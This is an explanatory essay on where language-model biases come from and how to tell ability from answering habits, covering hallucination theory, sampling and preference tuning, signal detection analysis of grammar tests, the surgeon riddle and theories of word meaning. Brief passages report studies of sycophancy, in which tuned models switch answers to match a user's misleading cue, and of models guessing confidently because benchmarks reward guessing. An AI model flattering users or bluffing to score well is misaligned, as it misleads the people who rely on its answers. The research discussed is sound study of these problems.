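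Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. Their exact theorem is slightly weaker. With *s* for the share of facts seen once and *N* for the number of training statements, it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent that

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

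For 100 million statements and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent. For one million statements, the correction for sample size grows from 0.015 to 0.118, and the floor drops to about 8 per cent.

The theorem doesn't show that every chatbot must invent facts, because a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. The result also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defines a fact as whatever the source of the documents contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version allows errors to be defined as falsehoods, but assumes that the training text contains none.

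Someone who had never heard of the nurse would not know the birthday either, so not knowing the date doesn't show that a model misunderstands "birthday". The bias is that the model guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 10 per cent sure of a date, guessing earns an expected 0.1 points and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost one point, the expected score for guessing would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so abstaining would be better.

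### From a lean to a rule

Pretraining discourages a model from exaggerating the biases in its training text, so when its output is more biased than that text, the cause is often something else. The simplest cause is the sampling step. If the network gives "she" a probability of 0.87 and "he" 0.13, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "she" to 98 per cent. If the program always picks the most likely word, the share is 100 per cent, and "he" never appears even though the training text used it 13 per cent of the time.

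The same thing can happen when a system labels pictures. In the 2017 experiment with images of cooking, a model's labels showed a wider gap between women and men than its training images did. To see how this could happen, imagine 100 pictures of people cooking, 60 women and 40 men, in which half of each group is too blurred to identify. If the model labels the 50 clear pictures correctly and calls every blurred figure a woman, it reports 80 women instead of 60.

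As with guesses about individual nurses, giving the same answer every time is more accurate than guessing randomly in the true proportions, with 80 labels right instead of about 76. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that exaggerates. In this example, the exaggeration comes from using a small advantage the same way every time, and a model that could make out the blurred figures would not exaggerate.

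Sometimes a model's scores strongly favour one option before the program picks a word. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of cases when a prompt called for a random choice among equally likely options. For some prompts, the top option's score exceeded the next by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1, and still over a thousand to one if the temperature is doubled. The study traces this bias to post-training.

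### What raters reward

Developers often train models on people's choices between replies, and people tend to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference helps explain why tuned models give such similar answers. They tested for the preference using 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the more typical reply, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

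Their model of the reward, leaving out a noise term, is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where *x* is the request, *y* the reply, and π<sub>ref</sub> the base model's probability. The weight α measures the taste for typical text. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Training on this reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that only chases reward can end up writing gibberish that happens to score well. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best compromise between reward and penalty is

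$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several replies are equally good, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the change is in the network's weights.

Applied to a choice between "she" at 0.87 and "he" at 0.13, with α at 0.57, the formula gives:

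| Penalty weight β | "She" if raters have no other preference | Extra reward "he" needs for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 1.3 |

These values only illustrate the mechanism, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token in whole replies. A heavy penalty keeps the model close to the bias it learned in pretraining, while under a light one the preference for typical text dominates. Either way, "he" becomes as likely as "she" only if raters reward "he" enough, so post-training can correct a stereotype but does not do so automatically. Resnik adds that raters and the developers who instruct them have biases. The dialect study also suggests that some associations survive the feedback.

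Experiments on post-training have given mixed results. It barely changed overall stereotype scores in tests by Yahia and colleagues, but it increased the share of women in OLMo 3's stories about workers. These experiments used different models and different measures. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two ready-made sentences, and a preference that looks stable in such a test may still have a larger effect when a model writes freely. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which used language models to predict people's judgements, found that after post-training the average error in one direction was larger and the answers varied much less.

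Sameness can also come from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model. The same review cites evidence that training on example replies preserves variety and that training on preferences reduces it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave outputs too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that further training could bring either closer to the target.

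Some biases hardly exist before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers in response to misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of the wrong option. Base models almost never changed their answers. This suggests that these biases have a different origin from stereotypes, which appear early in pretraining.

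### Telling the stages apart

With an open model, one can measure the same lean at every stage. These invented figures show how a chatbot might have arrived at 96 per cent women among its nurses:

| What is measured | Women among nurses (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 80 |
| Base model, temperature 1 | 81 |
| After training on example replies, temperature 1 | 84 |
| After training on preferences, temperature 1 | 90 |
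| The same model, temperature 0.7 | 96 |

Here pretraining reproduced the rate in the training text almost exactly, training on preferences added six points, and the lower temperature added another six. The comparison works only if the rate is measured the same way in every row. A base model may not follow the instruction "Write a story about a nurse", so all the models should continue the same opening sentence. The count from the training text should cover comparable passages, since nurses in novels may differ from nurses in news reports.

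A change from one row to the next shows when the bias grew, but not which data caused it. Finding the cause requires changing the data and retraining, with several random seeds to rule out chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did both for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. The study repeated the tuning of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with different random seeds, and swapped the data used to tune them. A bias that stays with the base model after the swap is more likely to come from pretraining, while one that follows the tuning data is more likely to come from post-training. The paper concludes that pretraining plants the biases and finetuning sways them.

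Outsiders have fewer ways to trace a bias in a closed model such as ChatGPT, because they usually lack its training text and base version. If the developer lets users set the temperature, they can test how much of the bias comes from the way words are sampled. They can also ask for five possible replies with a probability for each, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. If male nurses reappear in the replies, post-training probably made them rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them. If they don't, the bias may have come from the pretraining text or from a later stage, and users can't tell which from the outputs alone.

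## Separating what a model can do from how it happens to answer

Tracing a bias to its source does not show whether the model could have answered differently. A chatbot that refers to a nurse called Tom as "she" in a story may be unable to work out Tom's gender from the text. But if it gives the right gender when asked directly, the error is a failure of performance, not competence.

Successes need the same scrutiny. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's training text may have contained the questions, or the model may rely on a shallow regularity. For example, a model that answers "she" to every question about a nurse will get full marks if all the nurses in the test are women.

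*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer that deserves little credit. The researchers changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one edited puzzle, an island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon. In the original, which has 13 purple chameleons, they can't, for a subtle mathematical reason. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the easy version, but it worked through the proof for the original and found that the obstacle had gone, without ever mentioning the simple pairing.

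### Sensitivity and response bias

Researchers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, partly to study radar operators. It separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge says "yes". Two operators may see the screen equally well, but the one who is quicker to say "yes" will report more aircraft and raise more false alarms.

The theory assumes that every item gives the judge an impression of some strength. If the task is to judge grammar, good sentences seem more correct on average than bad ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge says "yes" whenever the impression passes a threshold. With *H* for the share of good sentences that get a "yes" and *F* for the share of bad ones that do, the theory defines two quantities:

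$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is 1.645. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad sentences. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages, and it is negative for a judge who leans towards "yes".

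Take a judge who says "yes" to 95 per cent of good sentences and 60 per cent of bad ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, the judge is right 67.5 per cent of the time, the average of 95 and 40. The sensitivity is 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39. A judge with no lean can have the same accuracy with much less sensitivity:

| Judge | "Yes" to good (%) | "Yes" to bad (%) | Accuracy (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
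| Leans towards "yes" | 95 | 60 | 67.5 | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| No lean, same accuracy | 67.5 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| No lean, same sensitivity | 75.7 | 24.3 | 75.7 | 1.39 | 0 |

The bias towards "yes" lowers this judge's accuracy by about eight points, but it could raise accuracy on a different test. If 80 per cent of the sentences were good, the biased judge would score 84 per cent, while the unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would still score 76. Something similar happened in the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, where one set of questions has a disproportionate number of "yes" answers. Newer models are less biased towards "yes", so they score lower on that set.

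The calculation assumes that impressions of good and bad sentences vary equally, and it fails when a judge says "yes" to all or none of the items of one kind. Low sensitivity can also have several causes. For example, a judge who misunderstands the question will score close to zero however much grammar they know.

### Do models know which sentences are grammatical?

A dispute over grammar depended on these distinctions. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023 whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and they asked each model about each sentence ten times. The models answered "yes" 74.7 per cent of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

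Since half the sentences were good, the share of "yes" answers and the accuracy together determine *H* and *F*. For davinci3, the model with the strongest lean, *H* is 94.7 per cent and *F* is 83.5. The formulas then give:

| Model | "Yes" answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0 | 57.0 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

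The model with the lowest accuracy, davinci3, has the highest sensitivity. Even so, an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be right only about 63 per cent of the time, so the bias toward "yes" masked little ability. Random variation in the answers did not mask much ability either. When Dentella and colleagues counted only the answer that each model gave most often to a sentence, accuracy rose on grammatical sentences and fell on ungrammatical ones.

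In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that to answer the question, a model has to both be sensitive to grammar and know what "grammatically correct" means. They therefore paired sentences that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, such as "the nurses are here" and "the nurses is here", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100 per cent on every construction except sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, on which people had scored only 47.1 per cent.

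They also gave the models the exact prompt that people had seen, which allowed only two answers, C for correct and N for not correct. This format removed davinci3's response bias towards "yes", but its sensitivity remained low and its accuracy stayed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people on the same prompt.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that comparing two sentences is easier than judging one. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They tested this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, and even the best cut-off classified only 58 to 60 per cent of the sentences correctly. They also complained that Hu and colleagues had marked answers too generously, accepting the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a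 choice of C.

The complaint about marking seems fair, but the cut-off is a poor test because total surprisal grows with every word. If a good sentence of 25 words averages 4 units per word and a bad one of four words averages 8, their totals are 100 and 32, so any cut-off high enough to accept the good sentence will also accept the bad one. A model could follow every rule of English and still fail the test, because the totals reflect length and rare words as well. Matched pairs cancel out those differences. Leivada and colleagues also say that breaking a rule is not a matter of degree. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) grants that this may be true of individual sentences, but points out that how strongly a model prefers one sentence in a pair can still reveal graded knowledge that matches people's judgements.

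The matched pairs show that grammar affected davinci3's predictions, but Leivada and colleagues are right that the pairs do not show the model could judge a single sentence when asked. Whether that effect counts as knowing the grammar depends on whether knowing it requires being able to report it, and most linguists think that speakers can follow rules they cannot state.

### Making the test less demanding

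If a model favours one answer, researchers can try to correct for this bias. In 2021 Tony Zhao and others proposed measuring it with a content-free prompt, which replaces the sentence to be judged with a meaningless string such as "N/A", so that any preference the model still shows cannot come from the sentence.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when the input is the content-free "N/A" and 0.70 when it is "The nurses is here". Dividing each answer's probability for the sentence by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for "yes" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for "no". Scaled to add up to one, these become 0.37 and 0.63, so the answer changes to "no". The correction multiplies the odds by the same factor for every sentence, so it moves the threshold without changing how the model ranks the sentences, and it cannot fix a bad ranking. It also assumes that "N/A" is neutral,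 which is doubtful for a model trained on millions of forms that contain it.

Psychologists who study children face a broader version of this problem. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names long before they can say the names, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses "task demands" for challenges that a test adds to the ability it is meant to measure. Putting the sums in an arithmetic test into a story adds a task demand. Larger numbers make the test harder without adding one, because handling numbers is part of the ability being tested.

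Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in openly available models. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The more demanding test required the model to write the answer, while the less demanding one only checked whether it gave "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model directly with measuring the probabilities it gave to the words.

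Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap was larger for smaller or less trained models. A small model's failure on a complicated prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Failure is stronger evidence for the largest models, which should cope better with an awkward format. The less demanding tests aren't neutral either, since offering only two answers leaves out other mistakes a model might make.

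A model may also give the right answer a high probability without ever producing it. Asked when Florence Nightingale opened her nursing school, it might give a probability of 0.40 to 1854, 0.35 to 1860 (the right answer) and the rest to other years. A program that always picks the most likely word will then output 1854 every time. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures such knowledge by how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one. It compares rankings based on a model's output probabilities with rankings based on its internal states, and finds that models can hold more factual knowledge than they express. Because ranking doesn't depend on a threshold, a general lean towards "yes" or "no" cannot distort it.

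### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Many people don't think of this because they expect surgeons to be men.

In 2025, researchers at New York's Mount Sinai hospital group and elsewhere tested language models on a version of the surgeon riddle that states that the surgeon is the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Simply expecting surgeons to be men doesn't explain this error, because a model with that bias would have answered correctly. The study also changed a standard medical ethics case, unrelated to gender, in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. In the new version the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding their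 refusal.

There are several other explanations, and each one predicts what will happen if the prompt is changed:

| Possible explanation | Change to the prompt | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the famous answer | Keep the facts but move them to a new setting, such as a plumber who won't hire his own son | The error disappears |
| "How is this possible?" implies that there is a puzzle | Ask how the surgeon is related to the boy | The error disappears |
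| The model takes the change for a typing mistake | State that the wording is deliberate | The error disappears |
| Associations between gender and occupation affect the answer | Replace the surgeon with a nurse | The error becomes more or less common |
| The model cannot combine the stated facts | Make any of these changes | The error remains |
| The answer was an unlucky sample | Repeat the same prompt many times | The error is rare |

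The programmer Simon Willison tried Claude Sonnet 4 on Riley Goodside's version of the surgeon riddle, in which the surgeon is "emphatically male" and also the boy's father. Willison (2025), *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, reports that the model answered that the boy must have two fathers. Anthropic had apparently met this problem before, since its system prompt for the previous model, Claude 3.7, told it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the puzzle was a new variant.

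Willison added that instruction and tried again. In the transcript, which he published as simonw (2025), Claude quoted the premise and pointed out that the wording differed from the traditional riddle. It then offered two fathers, an adoptive father and a stepfather. After hints that it had missed something obvious, it suggested a grandfather and then a second boy. It concluded that there was no puzzle only when told to think step by step.

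This is a single conversation, and the hints ruled out one wrong answer after another, but the exchange still makes some explanations less likely. Claude did not overlook the word "father" or mistake it for a typing error, since it quoted the word and commented on the change. It could also combine the facts, because it eventually did. The most plausible explanation is that it kept looking for a trick because the text looked like a riddle.

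Malek and colleagues tested the role of familiar wording more systematically. For 64 of their easy puzzles, they wrote another version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
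| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the setting was changed, so at least some of their errors on the easy versions came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle and not from an inability to solve the problem. The resemblance does not explain all of them, because GPT-4o still got 48 per cent of the problems wrong in a new setting, although they were meant to be obvious. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Models were nearly perfect on the originals but worse than people on the variants, and more structured prompts reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

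More recent models have not all overcome the problem. *The Riddle Riddle* pairs thirty riddles other than the surgeon one with plain questions that look almost the same. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the plain version, he rides out on Monday. The models averaged 84.9 per cent on the riddles and 50.7 per cent on the plain questions, while 100 people scored 50.5 and 80.5 per cent.

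Signal detection theory can separate two possible reasons for this reversal. If looking for a trick counts as a "yes", *H* is the share of genuine riddles on which a solver looked for one, and *F* is the share of plain questions. The published rates then give:

| Solver | Trick sought in riddles (%) | Trick sought in plain questions (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.3 | 11.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
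| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.8 | 37.3 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 77.8 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

These values are approximate, partly because a few of the riddles have literal answers. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 told riddles from plain questions about as well as people did, and differed mainly in how readily it treated a question as a trick. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a stronger bias and were somewhat worse at telling the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than people at telling them apart and had almost no bias, so language models do not inevitably make this error.

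Memorisation seems to contribute to this bias. The researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to answer the plain version correctly. All the models answered without reasoning first, and their developers have since released stronger ones. These scores may therefore overstate how often the best models of late 2026 make the mistake.

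### The same allowances for people

People make errors that nobody takes as proof of incompetence. According to *Language models and psychological sciences*, about 20 per cent of people believe that 400 is more even than 798. These people presumably know what "even" means, but if a model gave the same answer, a critic might well conclude that the model did not know.

In the grammar dispute, Dentella and colleagues attributed occasional human lapses to fatigue or distraction, and argued that neither could explain models' errors. Hu and colleagues replied that many of the supposed lapses were real differences in usage. For instance, 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key marked as wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) found a similar problem in another test, for which researchers had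 decided the right answers themselves. People's judgements went against the key on six of the seven sentences checked, and agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five. The paper also found that coders had marked a quarter of the models' open-ended answers too harshly or incorrectly.

Test conditions can favour either people or models. In the riddle study, people had no time limit, but the models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. The researchers also excluded eight human answers because the participants already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they could recite, which raised the models' scores on genuine riddles.

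Someone defending a model can go too far by blaming every failure on the test's format, and someone dismissing it can do the same by attributing every success to memory. Both explanations are testable, though. If the format caused a failure, the model should succeed when the format is simpler, and if memory caused a success, the model's score should fall on an unfamiliar version of the problem.

### What different patterns of results suggest

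A tester should repeat the prompt, vary its wording, and score right and wrong items separately before drawing a conclusion. Evidence from inside the network can then strengthen or overturn that conclusion.

| Pattern of evidence | Most reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| The error appears once in many runs of the same prompt | A sampling accident, which says little about ability |
| The model says "yes" too often but ranks good items above bad ones | Response bias, with the ability at least partly intact |
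| The lean disappears in a new format but accuracy stays near chance | The lean was not the main problem, and the model may lack the ability or misunderstand the task |
| The model fails when asked for a judgement, but its probabilities favour the right sentence | It is sensitive to the difference but has trouble reporting it |
| The model fails on familiar wording and succeeds when the same problem has a new setting | It has the ability, but the familiar text interferes |
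| The model succeeds on a famous problem and fails on simple variants, including reworded ones | The success probably came from memory |
| The model fails in every wording and format, and people succeed under the same conditions | Good evidence that it lacks the ability |
| People make the same error about as often | Weak evidence against the model's competence, unless the error also counts against theirs |

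## Testing whether the model tells a word's meaning from its usual associations

Someone who knows the word "nurse" would be puzzled by a nurse with no connection to healthcare, but not by a male nurse. Part of knowing a word seems to be knowing which facts belong to its meaning and which are only associated with it. Since 2016, researchers have disagreed about whether a program trained on text can tell these apart, and even about whether the difference is real.

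### The claim that bias is meaning

The dispute began when Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) wrote that "bias is identical to meaning" in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the study that found human associations in word embeddings. They used "bias" in the machine-learning sense of prior information, and reserved "prejudice" for biases that do harm. Their evidence was that a single measure of closeness between words recovered harmless associations, prejudices and employment facts alike, and nothing in the numbers distinguished knowledge from prejudice.

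In one of their examples, Google Translate turned the Turkish "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although "o" means both "he" and "she". Even so, they opposed debiasing, which removes gender from the embedding. They argued that the association is necessary for a program that uses old job advertisements to determine whether men or women did the work, while a program that ranks applicants must not act on it. Ideas of what counts as prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures. They therefore wanted to leave the embedding unchanged and control how a system acts on it, as Narayanan's post for Princeton CITP also recommended.

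Hal Daumé III objected that being female is not part of the definition of "nurse". He also suspected that the argument was circular. If a word's meaning is defined by the words that appear around it, then "she" is part of the meaning of "nurse" by definition, and the experiment did not discover this. Bryson softened the slogan in her reply to Daumé. After the study appeared in *Science* in 2017, without "necessarily" in its title, she wrote that she thought she and her two coauthors were "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft.

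Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, made the related criticism that the draft moves too easily from similarity in a vector space to meaning. An embedding is a compressed table of which words occur near which others, and such a table cannot prove a philosophical theory of meaning. Schmidt also disliked the advice that engineers consult ethicists before changing an embedding, because in practice it would mean telling them to do nothing, even though engineers don't need an ethicist to see that a job-recommendation program should be debiased.

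The claim by Narayanan and his co-authors that debiasing harms meaning can be partly tested. When Brunet and colleagues removed the newspaper articles that contributed most to an embedding's gender bias, most of the bias disappeared, but performance on analogies did not change significantly. Analogies are a crude test of meaning, but if the link between men and science were inseparable from what the words mean, we would expect performance to drop somewhat.

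### Resnik's three statements about nurses

Resnik and the 2016 draft both start from the fact that usage mixes meaning with prejudice. The draft treats this mixture as a reason to leave a model's representation of language alone, whereas Resnik sees it as the defect that developers need to repair.

He makes three statements about nurses, one about healthcare, one about blue work clothes and one about formal dresses. To separate the first from the other two, he asks what happens if someone denies it. He argues that it is a contradiction to say that a person is a nurse and does not work in healthcare, whereas a nurse in green is merely unusual. The two statements about clothes differ morally, because only the one about dresses invites unfair treatment.

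Pretraining scores a model only on how well its probabilities match the text. The model therefore learns to link "nurse" with both "hospital" and "she" from word frequencies, even though the first link comes from the word's meaning and the second from the way society assigns jobs. Deleting the sentences that pair "nurse" with "she" would not help much, because models also learn indirect links, such as the one between *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae through the word "outnumbered".

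The pretraining penalty alone does not establish Resnik's conclusion that models have no basis for telling a word's meaning from its usual associations. The penalty takes no account of grammar either, yet models learn grammar because it helps them predict text. They could learn to separate meaning from association for the same reason. People write "he is a nurse" without explaining it, but someone who wrote "she is a nurse who has never worked in healthcare" would probably go on to explain. A model that predicts the explanation has learned part of the difference between meaning and association.

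Resnik acknowledges this objection and concedes that he has no proof that models fail to discover the distinction. He asks his critics for a convincing counterargument or for evidence beyond a model's answers to direct questions. He wants more than direct answers because, in dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, models described Black people favourably when asked but still judged speakers of African American English harshly. He also grants that his conclusion could change if developers stopped relying on huge, largely unselected collections of text, or trained models on more than text. Many current models are also trained on pictures.

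As a remedy, Resnik suggests systems that separate a word's standing meaning, which is stable over long periods, from what the word conveys in a particular context. He writes that nothing in the standing meaning of "nurse" concerns gender. He also points to a study of how people write about immigrants. The standing meaning of "Mexican" includes being human and coming from a certain country, so the researchers could detect dehumanising passages by looking for contexts that suggested vermin or disease. However, someone building such a system has to decide what the standing meaning of a word includes.

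### Quine's attack on truth by definition

The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that anyone had found a principled way to decide this. His *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) attacked the belief in "some fundamental cleavage" between analytic truths, which rest on meanings alone, and synthetic truths, which rest on facts. "Bachelors are unmarried" is the usual example of an analytic truth, while "Nurses wear blue" would be synthetic.

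Quine's objection is that explanations of analyticity are circular, and it applies to "nurses work in healthcare." The sentence is supposed to be analytic because "nurse" means, among other things, a healthcare worker. Two expressions have the same meaning if one can replace the other without making a true sentence false, even in sentences about what must be the case. But saying that something must be the case means that denying it would be a contradiction, which is another way of calling it analytic. Sacramento State's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism by W.V. Quine*, a set of study notes, explains that Quine objects to the analytic-synthetic distinction because it rests on notions such as self-contradiction, which themselves need justifying, and not because it is hard to apply. Resnik's test for the healthcare statement relies on self-contradiction. In a footnote, he mentions the awkward case of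 a nurse on medical leave and leaves it to philosophers.

The history of the word supports Quine. "Nurse" once commonly meant a woman who breastfed or looked after someone else's child. It was then about as certain that a nurse was a woman as it is now that a nurse works in healthcare, and nobody could name the year when being a woman stopped being part of the word's meaning.

If Quine is right that no sharp boundary separates a word's meaning from its usual associations, it is unfair to fault a model for missing one. But his argument does not show that bias is meaning, because things can differ greatly in degree without a sharp boundary between them. In Quine's picture, our beliefs form a web in which any belief can be revised, though some are much harder to revise than others. One visit to a hospital where the nurses wear green would be enough to make someone give up "nurses wear blue",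 but it would take far more to make them give up "nurses work in healthcare". A competent speaker is sensitive to that difference, and researchers can test whether a model is too.

### Knowing a stereotype without relying on it

In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Hilary Putnam (1970) grants that "bachelor" has an explicit definition and that a hunter is one who hunts, but holds that the overwhelming majority of general names cannot be defined so simply. His main examples are natural kinds such as gold, lemons and tigers. In his view, speakers' knowledge of such words is largely a stereotype, which lecture notes from the University of Washington quote him as calling "a conventional idea of what an X looks like or acts like or is". Stripes are part of the stereotype of a tiger, but "tigers are striped" is not true by meaning alone, and an albino tiger is still a tiger.

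A stereotype in this sense can be false, but Putnam, in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, still made it one component of a word's meaning, alongside what the word refers to. Someone who didn't know that people think of tigers as striped would not have learned the English word "tiger".

"Woman" does not seem to belong to the stereotype of a nurse in the same way, as something a speaker has to know. A learner who was unaware of the association would miss something about English usage, such as why anyone says "male nurse". But they could still apply "nurse" correctly to every nurse on a ward, which a learner who didn't know that nurses look after patients could not do. Putnam's theory leaves some room for disagreement, especially as he developed it for tigers and gold rather than occupations.

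His account is more useful for separating knowledge of a stereotype from reliance on it. A competent speaker knows that tigers are typically striped and still calls the albino one a tiger, and can know that people picture nurses as women and still call Tom "he". Associations can also outlast the beliefs behind them. Bryson gives the example of the left hand, which people still link with badness, although hardly anyone in Europe has believed for centuries that it is bad. So a link between "nurse" and "she" in a model is not in itself evidence against the model's competence, but an inability to set that link aside when the text says the nurse is a man would be.

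### Airplanes, wings and passengers

Psychologists can measure the kind of differences Resnik has in mind without first deciding what a definition is. They use generics, which are statements about a kind that often allow exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that generics range from "squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, through "birds fly" and "ducks lay eggs", to "pit bulls attack children", which is true of only a few pit bulls.

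Sandeep Prasada and colleagues divide the properties in such statements into principled and statistical ones. Things have a principled property because of the kind of thing they are. Airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, but it sounds odd to say that they have passengers because they are airplanes. A principled property doesn't have to be part of a definition. Dogs have four legs because they are dogs, yet a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. Prasada and others have argued that nobody could learn the distinction between principled and statistical properties from associations, because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammatical form. If a model could learn the distinction from text, that would also weaken Resnik's argument.

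Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested this with 208 generic statements. The study was first presented at a conference in 2024, and its models are older still. Eighty-four people rated how true statements were on a scale from −3 to 3, with and without a "because" clause:

| Statement | Plain version | "Because they are airplanes" |
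|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

People also estimated each property's prevalence, meaning how common it is in its kind. Principled properties are usually more common than statistical ones, so a model's outputs could seem to reflect that wings are part of what it is to be an airplane when they reflected only that nearly all airplanes have them. The researchers therefore used regression, a statistical method that in effect compares principled and statistical properties of equal prevalence.

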